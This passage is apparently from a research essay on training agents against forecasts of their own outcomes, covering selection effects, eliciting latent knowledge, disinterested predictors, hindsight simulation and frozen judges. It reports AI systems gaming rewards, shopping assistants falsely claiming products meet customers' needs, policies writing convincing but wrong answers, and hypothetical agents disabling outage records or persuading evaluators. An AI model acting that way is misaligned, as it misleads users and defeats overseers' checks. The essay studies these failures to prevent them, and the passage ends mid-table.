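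These results show that the two-loss arrangement is practical when outcomes arrive within seconds. They don't show how well it prevents inflated forecasts, because the policy gained nothing from a favourable prediction. Montgomery and colleagues were able to train the policy first and then replay its saved attempts to train the predictors, because the predictions had no effect on what the policy learned. For the database agent, by contrast, the forecasts determine the rewards, so they affect which plans the policy learns to write.

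The policy's commands also changed as it learned. By step 200, a predictor that stopped training at step 100 was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than an updated one, and by step 500 it was 9.1 points less accurate. The database agent's forecaster would fall behind similarly, because the outcomes of the newest plans take 90 days to arrive.

### The selection effect

A separate forecaster can still be too optimistic about the plans that the policy ends up writing. Suppose ten plans each have a 0.70 chance of avoiding an outage. The forecaster's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, so it overrates and underrates plans equally often. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest forecast averages about 0.85, which is 0.15 too high.

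The excess grows with the number of plans.

| Plans compared | Average excess of the highest forecast | Average highest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Errors are rarely independent in practice. If the forecaster underestimates the risk of every plan that uses a certain copying tool, and all ten plans use it, that error doesn't affect the choice among them. When each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the excess for ten plans falls by half, to 0.08. The shared error still affects the forecasts, but it would do so without any selection.

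The excess also shrinks if some plans really are better than others. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the forecast errors and $v$ the standard deviation of the plans' true chances, which also follow a normal distribution. For ten plans,

$$\text{average excess} = 1.54 \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + v^2}}$$

With both at 0.1, the excess is 0.11. The chosen plan's true chance is also 0.11 above the average plan's, so picking the plan with the highest forecast gives a better plan than average, but the forecast overstates how good it is.

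In this case, the highest forecast is on average 0.22 above the mean, and half of that gap is real. The developers can remove the excess by moving every forecast halfway toward the mean, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A forecaster trained with a proper scoring rule on enough plans of this kind would learn to make this correction itself, because the corrected forecasts would score better.

The correction works only for the kinds of plans in the forecaster's training data, and training the policy changes which kinds it writes. Each update makes overrated plans more common, so after thousands of updates the policy may mostly write kinds of plans that were rare in that data. Moving forecasts halfway toward the old average may then correct them far too little.

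Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of neural networks to predict what would happen in simulated control tasks, and trained a policy on those predictions. In some runs of a pole-balancing task, the networks predicted high rewards for the policy, but it earned close to zero in the task itself.

Pacchiano and colleagues deliberately made selection stronger than usual to encourage exploration. For every action, their software used the highest reward and the most promising next state that any network predicted. This favoured the least accurate networks, whose predictions also differed most from the group average.

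The damage grew with the number of networks the software could choose from. With three networks, the policy solved the balancing task after about 2,000 steps on average, and with ten it needed 5,850. This fits the arithmetic above, since the highest of three independent errors averages 0.85 standard deviations and the highest of ten averages 1.54. Excluding networks whose predicted returns were too far from the average reduced the ten-network figure to about 3,300 steps.

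Developers can also reduce the selection effect by averaging the forecasts of several forecasters instead of taking the highest. Averaging ten forecasts with independent errors would cut the standard deviation of the error from 0.1 to 0.03, and the excess for ten plans from 0.15 to 0.05. The benefit would be smaller for forecasters trained on the same records, because they would share many errors.

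Developers could also keep one forecaster out of the grading and use it only to check the chosen plans. If its errors are independent of the grading forecaster's, selecting plans that the grading forecaster rates highly doesn't make the checking forecaster too optimistic about them. Training the two on records of different migrations would help make their errors independent, though both would still miss any risk that appears in neither set of records.

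### The information gap

The policy may have information about its plan that a separate forecaster lacks. The database agent, for example, may have spent an hour reading code and running tests before writing its plan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a policy often has to capture how its environment works to act well, even if nobody trains it to make predictions. A separate forecaster has to learn much of this again, and it may be given only the finished plan. Asking the policy for the forecast avoids both problems.

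Missing information can make a forecaster too optimistic. Suppose the agent tests the backup before half of its migrations. Those migrations succeed 90% of the time and the others 50%, but the written plans look the same. The forecaster gives every plan a 70% chance of success, which is right on average but too high for the migrations without a backup test.

The agent then gets no reward for testing the backup. If the developers also apply a small penalty for long runs, training will teach it to skip the test. The success rate falls to 0.50, the forecasts stay at 0.70, and the optimism bias grows from zero to 0.20. This is another selection effect, but here the errors come from missing information instead of random noise.

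The agent's own forecast could distinguish the two groups, but rewarding the agent for high forecasts would erase the difference. A better option is to let the separate forecaster read the agent's command log and inspect the database, so that it could check whether the agent had tested the backup. Giving it the agent's explanation as well would add information, but would also let the agent's wording sway the forecast.

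Developers could instead ask the agent for facts, such as whether it tested the backup, and train it to answer correctly in cases they can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no training method based on feedback about an agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that always tells the truth and one that tells evaluators what they would believe can give the same answers throughout training. Such training may still often work, since the theorem rules out only a guarantee.

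A forecaster can similarly have information that the evaluator lacks. In the vault example, a sequence of commands might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera shows it still in place. An accurate predictor would predict the false footage, and the evaluator would approve the commands. Christiano and colleagues reason that the predictor must contain some information about the tampering, since it could not otherwise predict the footage so well.

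The database agent could find a plan that switches off the software for recording outages. If the forecaster learned from those records, it would correctly predict that they would show no outage. Comparing its forecasts with the records would reveal no optimism bias, because the records would be wrong too.

Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. The reporter might learn to translate the predictor's information into plain answers, or to state what a person would conclude from the video. The two kinds would do equally well in training, but only the first would reveal tampering that people can't detect. The researchers describe several ways to favour the first kind and, for each, a case in which it could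 fail.

### A forecaster trained only on fixed data

Selection can favor forecasts that influence events, even when the forecaster has its own weights. Suppose the developers try out several versions of the forecaster and keep the one with the best (lowest) Brier score on new migrations. The company assigns its best engineers to migrations with high forecasts. As a result, 90% of migrations succeed after a published forecast of 0.90, and 50% succeed after a forecast of 0.50. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.25. The developers will keep a version that publishes 0.90, because its forecasts make the outcomes easier to predict.

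Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a stricter design to prevent this. They call a predictor "disinterested" if training gives it no stake in what its predictions bring about. To achieve this, they require consequence-invariant training, in which the objective and every update depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, meaning the probabilities assumed before seeing the data. The target is the Bayesian posterior

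$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ observations. The posterior gives the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data.

This requirement rules out rewarding a predictor for the results of its answers or choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release, as in the example above. Developers can still record what happened after a prediction, but they can use those outcomes only in a new training run with a larger dataset. For the database agent, the forecaster would stay fixed while the policy trained, and step 6 of the scheme would start a new run. The forecaster's earlier forecasts would still affect which migrations appear in the later data, but no training run would reward it for that influence.

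A disinterested predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an action and have the predictor estimate its effects. If publishing any one of several answers would make that answer true, as with 0.90 and 0.50 above, the surrounding software selects one by explicit rules that people can audit.

The design also changes the dataset so that direct measurements and proven statements enter as facts, and most other text enters as a record of who said what. If an engineer's report states that a migration caused no outage, the dataset records that the engineer wrote this, and the predictor separately assigns a probability that an outage happened. This should discourage the predictor from repeating what people tend to say.

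### What Bengio and colleagues prove

Their main theorem concerns predictors that could cause serious harm. The predictor works behind a guardrail, software that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if the risk of that harm would exceed a set threshold despite the guardrail, with the risk measured by the posterior $P_n$. The theorem limits the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any step $t$:

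$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \leq C_{bad} \, R_{shell}$$

Here $Q$ is a predictor and $\nu_t$ is the distribution of predictors that training could have produced by step $t$. If all the predictors that random initialization could produce are sorted into bands with similar training losses, $R_{shell}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. $C_{bad}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in each band and training could multiply the share by 100, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most 1 in 10,000.

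Those numbers are invented. The inequality requires only that training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors within a band, so the safety case depends mainly on the arguments that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{shell}$ is small because the harms they consider require many mistaken safety estimates that fit together, which would rarely happen by chance. They argue that $C_{bad}$ is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours such a pattern.

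The wider argument also assumes that the training loss is lowest when the predictor matches the posterior, that the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, and that the prior and the data were not chosen to steer events. The claims about accuracy assume ever more data and computation, and the researchers rely on safety margins and withheld answers to handle a real predictor's errors.

### Objections to the disinterested predictor

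A predictor might develop a goal of its own even though nothing in training rewards one. Bengio and colleagues reply that to pursue that goal, the predictor would still have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and that at any given level of loss, few predictors do so. This reply again assumes that $R_{shell}$ and $C_{bad}$ are small.

They also concede that their design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The predictor can support an answer with explicit statements in ordinary language, each with a probability, and training penalizes inconsistent ones. But it might also have information that such statements can't express, which people could not inspect.

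The design would be hard to build. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that sorts facts from claims must achieve, but they don't supply a complete algorithm for it. Developers would also have to train the predictor from scratch. The researchers suggest a cheaper first test, which is to fine-tune an existing language model on data prepared in this way and measure whether it becomes safer and more accurate.

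For optimism bias, the theorem's most important limitation is that it covers goals arising inside the predictor but not agents that use its predictions. It also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which a policy trained on the forecasts can exploit. These mistakes don't need to form a coordinated pattern, because the policy learns to write plans whose risks the forecaster underestimates.

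An exact posterior would avoid the selection effect on average if its prior were right, because it already includes the correction toward the average that the ten plans needed. A real predictor only approximates the posterior, and the policy's training favours plans for which the approximation is too high. If those errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-looking of 100 equally good plans would get a forecast about 0.25 too high, even if the result did not affect the forecaster's reward.

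## Keeping the policy's own account out of the forecast

Training the agent on its reward doesn't change a forecaster that has its own weights, but the agent can still influence what the forecaster reads. The database agent submits its commands with an account of what they do and why the migration should go well. If the forecaster reads this account, the agent gets more reward by writing accounts that make the forecast more optimistic. The same applies to human forecasters.

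Suppose the agent writes its commands $c$ first and the account $x$ afterwards. As with the plan and the forecast earlier, the policy gradient has a separate term for each. If the forecast depends only on the commands, every account of the same commands has the same advantage $A(c)$, and the account term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[A(c) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s, c)\right] = A(c) \, \nabla_\theta \sum_x \pi_\theta(x \mid s, c) = 0$$

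The sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The reward therefore doesn't directly push accounts to be more optimistic, though they could still change through spillover.

The remedy is harder to apply to an assistant that only gives advice. Its text is its action, because it affects the world only through what people do after reading it.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

In *RLHS* (2025; final version in Findings of ACL 2026), Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this harder case with assistants that help people choose products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends, so they have to guess how their purchase will turn out, and that guess depends on what the assistant told them. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the rater sees a model's simulation of the purchase's outcome before giving feedback.

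Let $z^H$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the state of the world, such as which features each product has. $EU(s, z^H)$ is the customer's expected utility if the world is in state $s$ and the customer acts on $z^H$. The foresight value averages this over the customer's own beliefs, $b^H$:

$$\overrightarrow{V}(z^H) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z^H)}\left[EU(s, z^H)\right]$$

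The hindsight value averages it over the beliefs of the AI's world model, $P^W$:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z^H) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\left[EU(s, z^H)\right]$$

The conversation affects both values because it affects what the customer buys. In the foresight value, it also affects the beliefs used to judge the purchase, so a false claim can raise the value. In the hindsight value, those beliefs depend on the world model's internal state, $z^W$. Liang and colleagues keep $z^W$ independent of the conversation by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Despite its name, the hindsight value is a forecast, because the world model simulates the outcome before anything has happened.

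In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and prefers the cheapest one that has it. Option C has 8K and costs $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give the resolution. They score a purchase at −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0.

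Suppose B has a 30% chance of being 8K. The assistant can falsely claim that B is 8K, or admit that the listing doesn't say. The table gives the value of each statement, including its value under a simulator that wrongly estimates the chance at 60%.

| Assistant's statement | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value, accurate simulator | Hindsight value, optimistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
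| B has 8K | B | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| B's resolution is not listed | C | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The false claim has the higher foresight value because the customer believes it. It has the lower hindsight value even with the optimistic simulator, and would have the higher one only if B's simulated chance were above 87%. The simulator may be wrong about B, but the assistant can't increase that error by changing what it tells the customer, so outcomes simulated by the AI's own world model can still help.

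The selection effect remains. If the simulator put B's chance at 90%, training would teach the assistant to steer customers to B.

### The marketplace experiment

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. Each scenario had three products from one of ten categories, with eight features per product. The listing gave each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The assistant saw the whole listing, while the customer saw at most the prices.

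A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. Under immediate feedback, it chose without information about what the purchase led to, while under partial hindsight it was first given the result of whether the purchased product met the requirement. Each task used 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,200 separate scenarios for testing.

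The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm that uses a reward model fitted to the comparisons, and DPO trains the model directly on the comparisons. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Simulator | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
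| PPO | Partial hindsight | Assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement.

With PPO, partial hindsight reduced the gap between satisfaction and utility from 1.68 to 0.23. This gap is the experiment's nearest counterpart to optimism bias, although satisfaction isn't a probability. But the resulting utility of 0.18 was only slightly better than the 0 customers would get by buying nothing. Liang and colleagues found the same contrast between immediate and hindsight feedback for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

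The shopping training also affected performance on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the assistants trained on immediate feedback had learned. The group varied the listing for the cheapest product and recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted.

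| Feature in the listing | Claimed present before training | Claimed present after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also asked the model about the feature in multiple-choice form and used the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its beliefs. They concluded that training had mainly changed what the assistant told customers, not its information about the products. Rewarding a policy on its own forecasts, by contrast, can change the forecast itself.

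False claims increased most for unspecified features. A forecast of the 90 days after a migration resembles that case, because nobody can look up the answer.

### The study with human customers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Each of the ten scenarios had ten participants per version. Participants had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price. It replied with answers generated in advance.

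After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose to keep or return the product. The regret rate measures how often buyers regretted the purchase.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
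| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost equal, although one assistant was much worse. Liang and colleagues found that these ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained assistant, but found no significant correlation for the other.

The study is good evidence that people can be satisfied with advice that harms them, and that training with simulated outcomes can reduce the harm. But the purchases were simulated and there were only ten scenarios. The study also didn't include the model from before training, so it can't show how much of the difference came from immediate feedback making the assistant worse and how much from hindsight making it better.

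Liang and colleagues had used a model in place of human customers during training, so they separately tested how closely its choices matched people's. In ten training scenarios with 30 participants each, the model's preferred conversation always matched the majority's, and its shopping decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

### Limits of simulated hindsight

Using Llama-2-7B itself to simulate the outcomes gave most of the benefit of using the much larger simulator. But the model only had to work out whether a product met a stated requirement, which is far easier than forecasting three months of database traffic. Liang and colleagues also appear to have collected the comparisons before fine-tuning the assistant. If so, the result doesn't show what happens when training also changes the simulator.

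The rater read the conversations as well as the simulated outcomes, so the assistant's wording could affect the rating even though it couldn't affect the simulated outcome of a given purchase.

Partial hindsight also fails to penalize some omissions. In another example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which options A ($950) and B ($770) both had. The hindsight-trained assistant said that A was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. The scoring rule gives that purchase $770/950 = 0.81$ instead of 1. But a customer who learns only that A has adjustable racks has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals the full information, but real customers rarely learn about the products they didn't buy.

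Their theorem concerns how far ahead the rater needs to see. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between fixed limits $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, and that each step counts for a factor $\gamma$ less than the one before. It also assumes a "Boltzmann-rational" rater, who usually picks the better of two histories and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. If $R$ and $R'$ are the full long-run rewards of the two histories, a rater who sees $N$ steps ahead prefers the first with a probability in the range

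$$\sigma\left(k\left(R - R' \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}\right)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $k$ is how strongly the rater responds to differences. The term after $\pm$ shrinks as $N$ grows, so the rater's choices approach those of someone who could see the whole future.

How fast the uncertain term shrinks with more hindsight depends on $\gamma$. Suppose steps are daily, rewards are between 0 and 1, and we have 90 days of hindsight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the uncertain term is 0.0007, while the largest possible difference between two histories is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the uncertain term is 40 and the largest possible difference is 100. If a bad migration can cause damage for years, 90 days of hindsight may miss much of it.

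The theorem has no term for errors in the simulation. It also assumes that the rater's preferences are fixed.

### Judging before or after the event

The main objection to judging actions in hindsight is that an action can change people's preferences as well as their circumstances. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the person thinks paperclips are great and spends their time making them. If people judge outcomes in hindsight, this one counts as a success.

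The database agent could exploit later approval in the same way. Suppose its plan shuts the system down for half an hour every Sunday. After three months, the operations team has grown used to the shutdowns and approves of the migration. An evaluator who read a forecast of 13 shutdowns before the migration might have rejected the plan.

Simulated hindsight has this problem too if the rater takes the point of view of a customer the assistant has already influenced. The simulated customers in the marketplace had fixed requirements, but a real assistant might earn a good hindsight rating by persuading a customer that 8K doesn't matter.

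Predictions should be learned from real outcomes, but people should judge the predicted outcomes before anyone acts. In the scheme with a separate forecaster, the forecaster is trained on records of finished migrations, and today's evaluator grades the outcomes it predicts. A plan can't improve its grade by changing the team's preferences later, because the evaluator grades it before it has had any effect. The evaluator should not read the agent's account either, because it could persuade them directly.

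| Source of the predicted outcome | When people judge | What the agent can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who has read the account | Before the action | Persuasive accounts |
| Observation of the real outcome | After the action | Actions that change what people approve of |
| Separate forecaster that has not read the account | Before the action | Plans that the forecaster overrates |

Judging beforehand works only if the evaluator can understand the predicted outcome. An evaluator who can't may instead judge by whether the people in the predicted future seem happy, which again rewards the policy for changing their preferences. The same problem arises if the forecaster predicts the team's written review of the migration instead of measurements such as failed requests and response times.

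For influences that people can't recognize, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible futures. In their example, a person can tell that an advertisement swayed them, without knowing how it works, if they see that after almost any other advertisement they would have thought a life of making paperclips was bad.

This comparison can also mislead. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, people in most possible futures would have worse judgment than people today. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions similar to the ones people are used to. They present the approach as a best guess that needs much more work.

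For the distant future, they propose judging in short steps, where each person decides which version of their near-future self to trust with the next decision. Small errors could accumulate, but they point out that people already take this risk whenever they make choices that shape who they become. A 90-day migration probably doesn't need this chain of judgments, because today's evaluator can understand a predicted list of outages.

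Judging beforehand also has a drawback, because it leaves out what people learn from experience. The operations team might discover after two months that the new database makes routine work much easier, a benefit nobody had thought to include in the grade.

### What hiding the account costs

In the marketplace, hiding the conversation from the simulator lost no information about the products, because the listing contained all the information the assistant had about them. But some of the database agent's information may appear only in its account, such as an undocumented dependency it found while reading old code, and a forecaster without access to the account can't use that information.

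Hiding the policy's account works against the aim of eliciting latent knowledge. An answer in the forum discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* explains that this aim is to draw out knowledge that only the model has, before people judge its actions.

But letting the forecaster read the account may not preserve the information for long. In the earlier example, the agent tests the backup before half of its migrations, which raises the success rate of those migrations from 50% to 90%. If its accounts truthfully state whether it ran the test, a forecaster that reads them can correctly forecast 0.90 or 0.50.

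Rewarding those forecasts teaches the agent to claim that it always ran the test. If the agent still runs it only half the time, the forecasts average 0.90 while 70% of the migrations succeed, a bias of 0.20. Once the forecaster is trained on the new outcomes, it learns to ignore the claim and forecasts 0.70 for every plan. It then does no better than a forecaster that never saw the agent's account.

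Developers can keep some of the information in the policy's account by checking it against the command log and giving the forecaster only the confirmed facts, in a fixed format. This removes the persuasive wording and false claims, but also judgments that no program can check, such as a warning that the old code looks fragile.

Developers can test whether the accounts contain useful information by forecasting finished migrations with and without them and checking whether the accounts improve the Brier score. They can also attach accounts from an early and a late checkpoint to the same commands. If the late accounts produce higher forecasts, the agent has learned to write more favourable accounts.

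In *Machine Bullshit*, the assistant's multiple-choice answers remained more accurate than its claims to customers. Developers could therefore also ask the agent neutral questions, keep the answers out of its reward, and use them to decide which plans to inspect more closely.

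## Frozen copies of the forecaster

A separately trained forecaster needs records of past plans and their outcomes, and developers may have few of them for a new kind of task. An easier option is to save a copy of the agent before training and have the copy make the forecasts. The copy's weights stay fixed, or frozen, while training changes the policy's weights.

Most of the experiments on freezing involve models that judge finished work. The exception is a robot experiment in which the reward is a forecast of whether the current attempt will succeed.

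### Saving and refreshing the copy

For the database agent, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Before training, the developers save the agent's weights as $\phi_0$.
2. The policy, which starts from the same weights, drafts migration plans.
3. The saved copy reads each plan and forecasts the chance of 90 days without an outage.
4. The evaluator grades the plan on the copy's forecast, and the grade updates only the policy's weights.
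5. The developers may later refresh the copy, which means replacing it with a newer forecaster.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, trained chemistry models this way, with the copy as a judge. The policy might write a description $y$ of a molecule $x$. A fixed copy of the same model then measures how well the description identifies the molecule:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\phi(x_i \mid x_{<i}, y)$$

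Here $x_1, \dots, x_L$ are the tokens of the molecule's written formula, so the reward is high when the copy could easily reconstruct the formula from the description. An output that just repeated the formula would also score well, so Kong and colleagues add a check on the output's format. In an iterative version, the model then learns the reverse task, and each round uses a new copy of the updated model to compute the reward.

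Developers can also refresh the copy gradually. After each update to the policy's weights $\theta$, they move the copy's weights a small step toward them:

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha \theta + (1 - \alpha) \phi$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, half of the original copy's weight in this average is gone after 69 updates.

### What freezing guarantees

With a copy that is never refreshed, the reward for plan $a$ with description $x$ in situation $s$ is

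$$r = q_{\phi_0}(s, a, x)$$

The policy's weights $\theta$ don't appear in this formula, so training can't raise the reward by changing the forecaster. The same plan with the same description gets the same reward throughout training, or the same average reward if the copy samples its forecast. The developers still have to remove the policy's own forecast from the text the copy reads, because the copy might repeat it.

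The average reward can still rise because the policy writes different plans. If $p$ is a plan's true chance of success, the average reward under policy $\pi$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[q_{\phi_0}] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[p] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[q_{\phi_0} - p]$$

The last term is the optimism bias, and freezing the copy doesn't keep it from growing. In the earlier example, plan A has a true chance of 0.70 and a forecast of 0.90, and plan B has a true chance of 0.85 and a forecast of 0.80. A policy that writes each plan half the time has an average forecast of 0.85, a success rate of 0.775 and a bias of 0.075. If training leads it to write only plan A, the average forecast rises to 0.90, the success rate falls to 0.70 and the bias grows to 0.20, even though the copy's forecasts of the two plans haven't changed.

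The frozen copy also keeps any overconfidence and blind spots the agent had before training, which may have limited the policy in *Soft-SVeRL*'s frozen-verifier run.

### Answers that a frozen judge over-rates

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used frozen judges to measure how far training can raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 school arithmetic problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

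For the model with 4 billion parameters, the judge accepted 72% of answers on the full test set before training and 94% afterwards, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A more lenient judge could have caused that rise, so Zhou took 128 of the test problems and had the starting version of each model judge wrong answers from before and after training.

| Model | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
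|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The judge's weights were the same before and after training, and the number of wrong answers barely changed, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. Those that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average, with tidy working and faulty arithmetic.

Here the frozen judge measured the problem, while the training signal came from the model's judgments of its own answers. But the model judged each round's answers before that round's update, so the first-round judge was the starting model.

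A control run shows that rewarding the model for the judge's approval caused the inflation. That reward raised the judge's acceptance rate by 0.14 and left accuracy flat. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy changed by less than 0.01.

Judges not used in training also accepted the wrong answers. The next table shows how often different judges accepted the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on the full test set in one training run.

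| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 0.44 | 0.55 |

When the policy was trained directly on the unanimous verdict of the three model families, the three judges together accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%. If forecasters share blind spots in the same way, the database agent's developers would get only limited protection from borrowing another company's frozen forecaster or combining several.

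The inflation doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose clearly in three of five runs and stayed roughly flat in the other two.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy also depends on how often the policy is wrong. It can't exceed one minus the accuracy, because the judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter model reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09. Optimism bias in forecasts has the same limit, since no probability exceeds 1. If 70% of migrations succeed, the bias can be at most 0.30, while an agent that usually fails can inflate its forecasts by much more.

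The selection effect can also make a frozen judge, used in place of a forecaster, misleading even when nobody trains the policy. In another test, a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. For a single program, the acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the hidden tests. For the program it rated highest of the 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

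Zhou found a remedy for problems with a definite answer. The Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself, but only about 1% when made to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou also trained a policy on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

The judge has to be able to solve the problem, though. On the coding problems, committing to a solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse. The database forecaster can't write down a comparable answer, because nobody can work out in advance whether an outage will happen and because its forecast has to depend on the plan.

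### A fixed score against one that changes with the policy

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, compared a fixed scorer with one that changed along with the policy. They trained language models on mathematics problems and rewarded "self-certainty", which is neither a verdict on the answer nor a forecast of its consequences. It measures how far the model's predictions for each next token are from treating every token as equally likely:

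$$u(x, o) = \frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\left(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, o_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $o$ is the response and $|o|$ is its length in tokens. $U$ gives every token the same probability, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ.

When the starting model computed the self-certainty score, the policy began to exploit it around the 100th update by appending a second, already solved problem to its answers. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The extra text probably raised the score because self-certainty is an average over tokens. For example, if 200 tokens of real work average 10, adding 300 tokens of easy, predictable text that average 20 raises the score from 10 to 16.

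In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training stayed stable when the current model computed the score. That looks like the opposite of the *Soft-SVeRL* result, where accuracy fell with shared weights and held steady with a frozen copy. The difference may partly come from how the score was used in training. Zhao and colleagues normally treated the score as a constant and only made high-scoring responses more likely. When they trained the model to raise its score directly, performance collapsed even though the scorer was up to date. The *Soft-SVeRL* reward may have trained the verdicts directly in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues also penalized drift from the starting model, while the *Soft-SVeRL* run had no such penalty.

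The comparison covers only one kind of score, and stable accuracy doesn't show that the changing score was unbiased. Models trained on their own self-certainty gave their answers higher scores overall, though those scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than scores after ordinary training on correct answers. If forecasts rose overall in the same way, they would be biased toward optimism even if they ranked the plans well.

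### When the copy falls behind the policy

A frozen copy can also become less useful because the policy improves beyond it. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *J-Zero* with three models. A Challenger writes difficult tasks, a Solver learns to answer them, and a Judge, which is a separate reward model, scores the finished answers. The experiment therefore doesn't involve forecasts.

Chu and colleagues keep the Judge fixed while the other two train, then update it at the end of each round. They compared this with a version whose Judge never changed. The table gives average benchmark scores for a Solver with 4 billion parameters.

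| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
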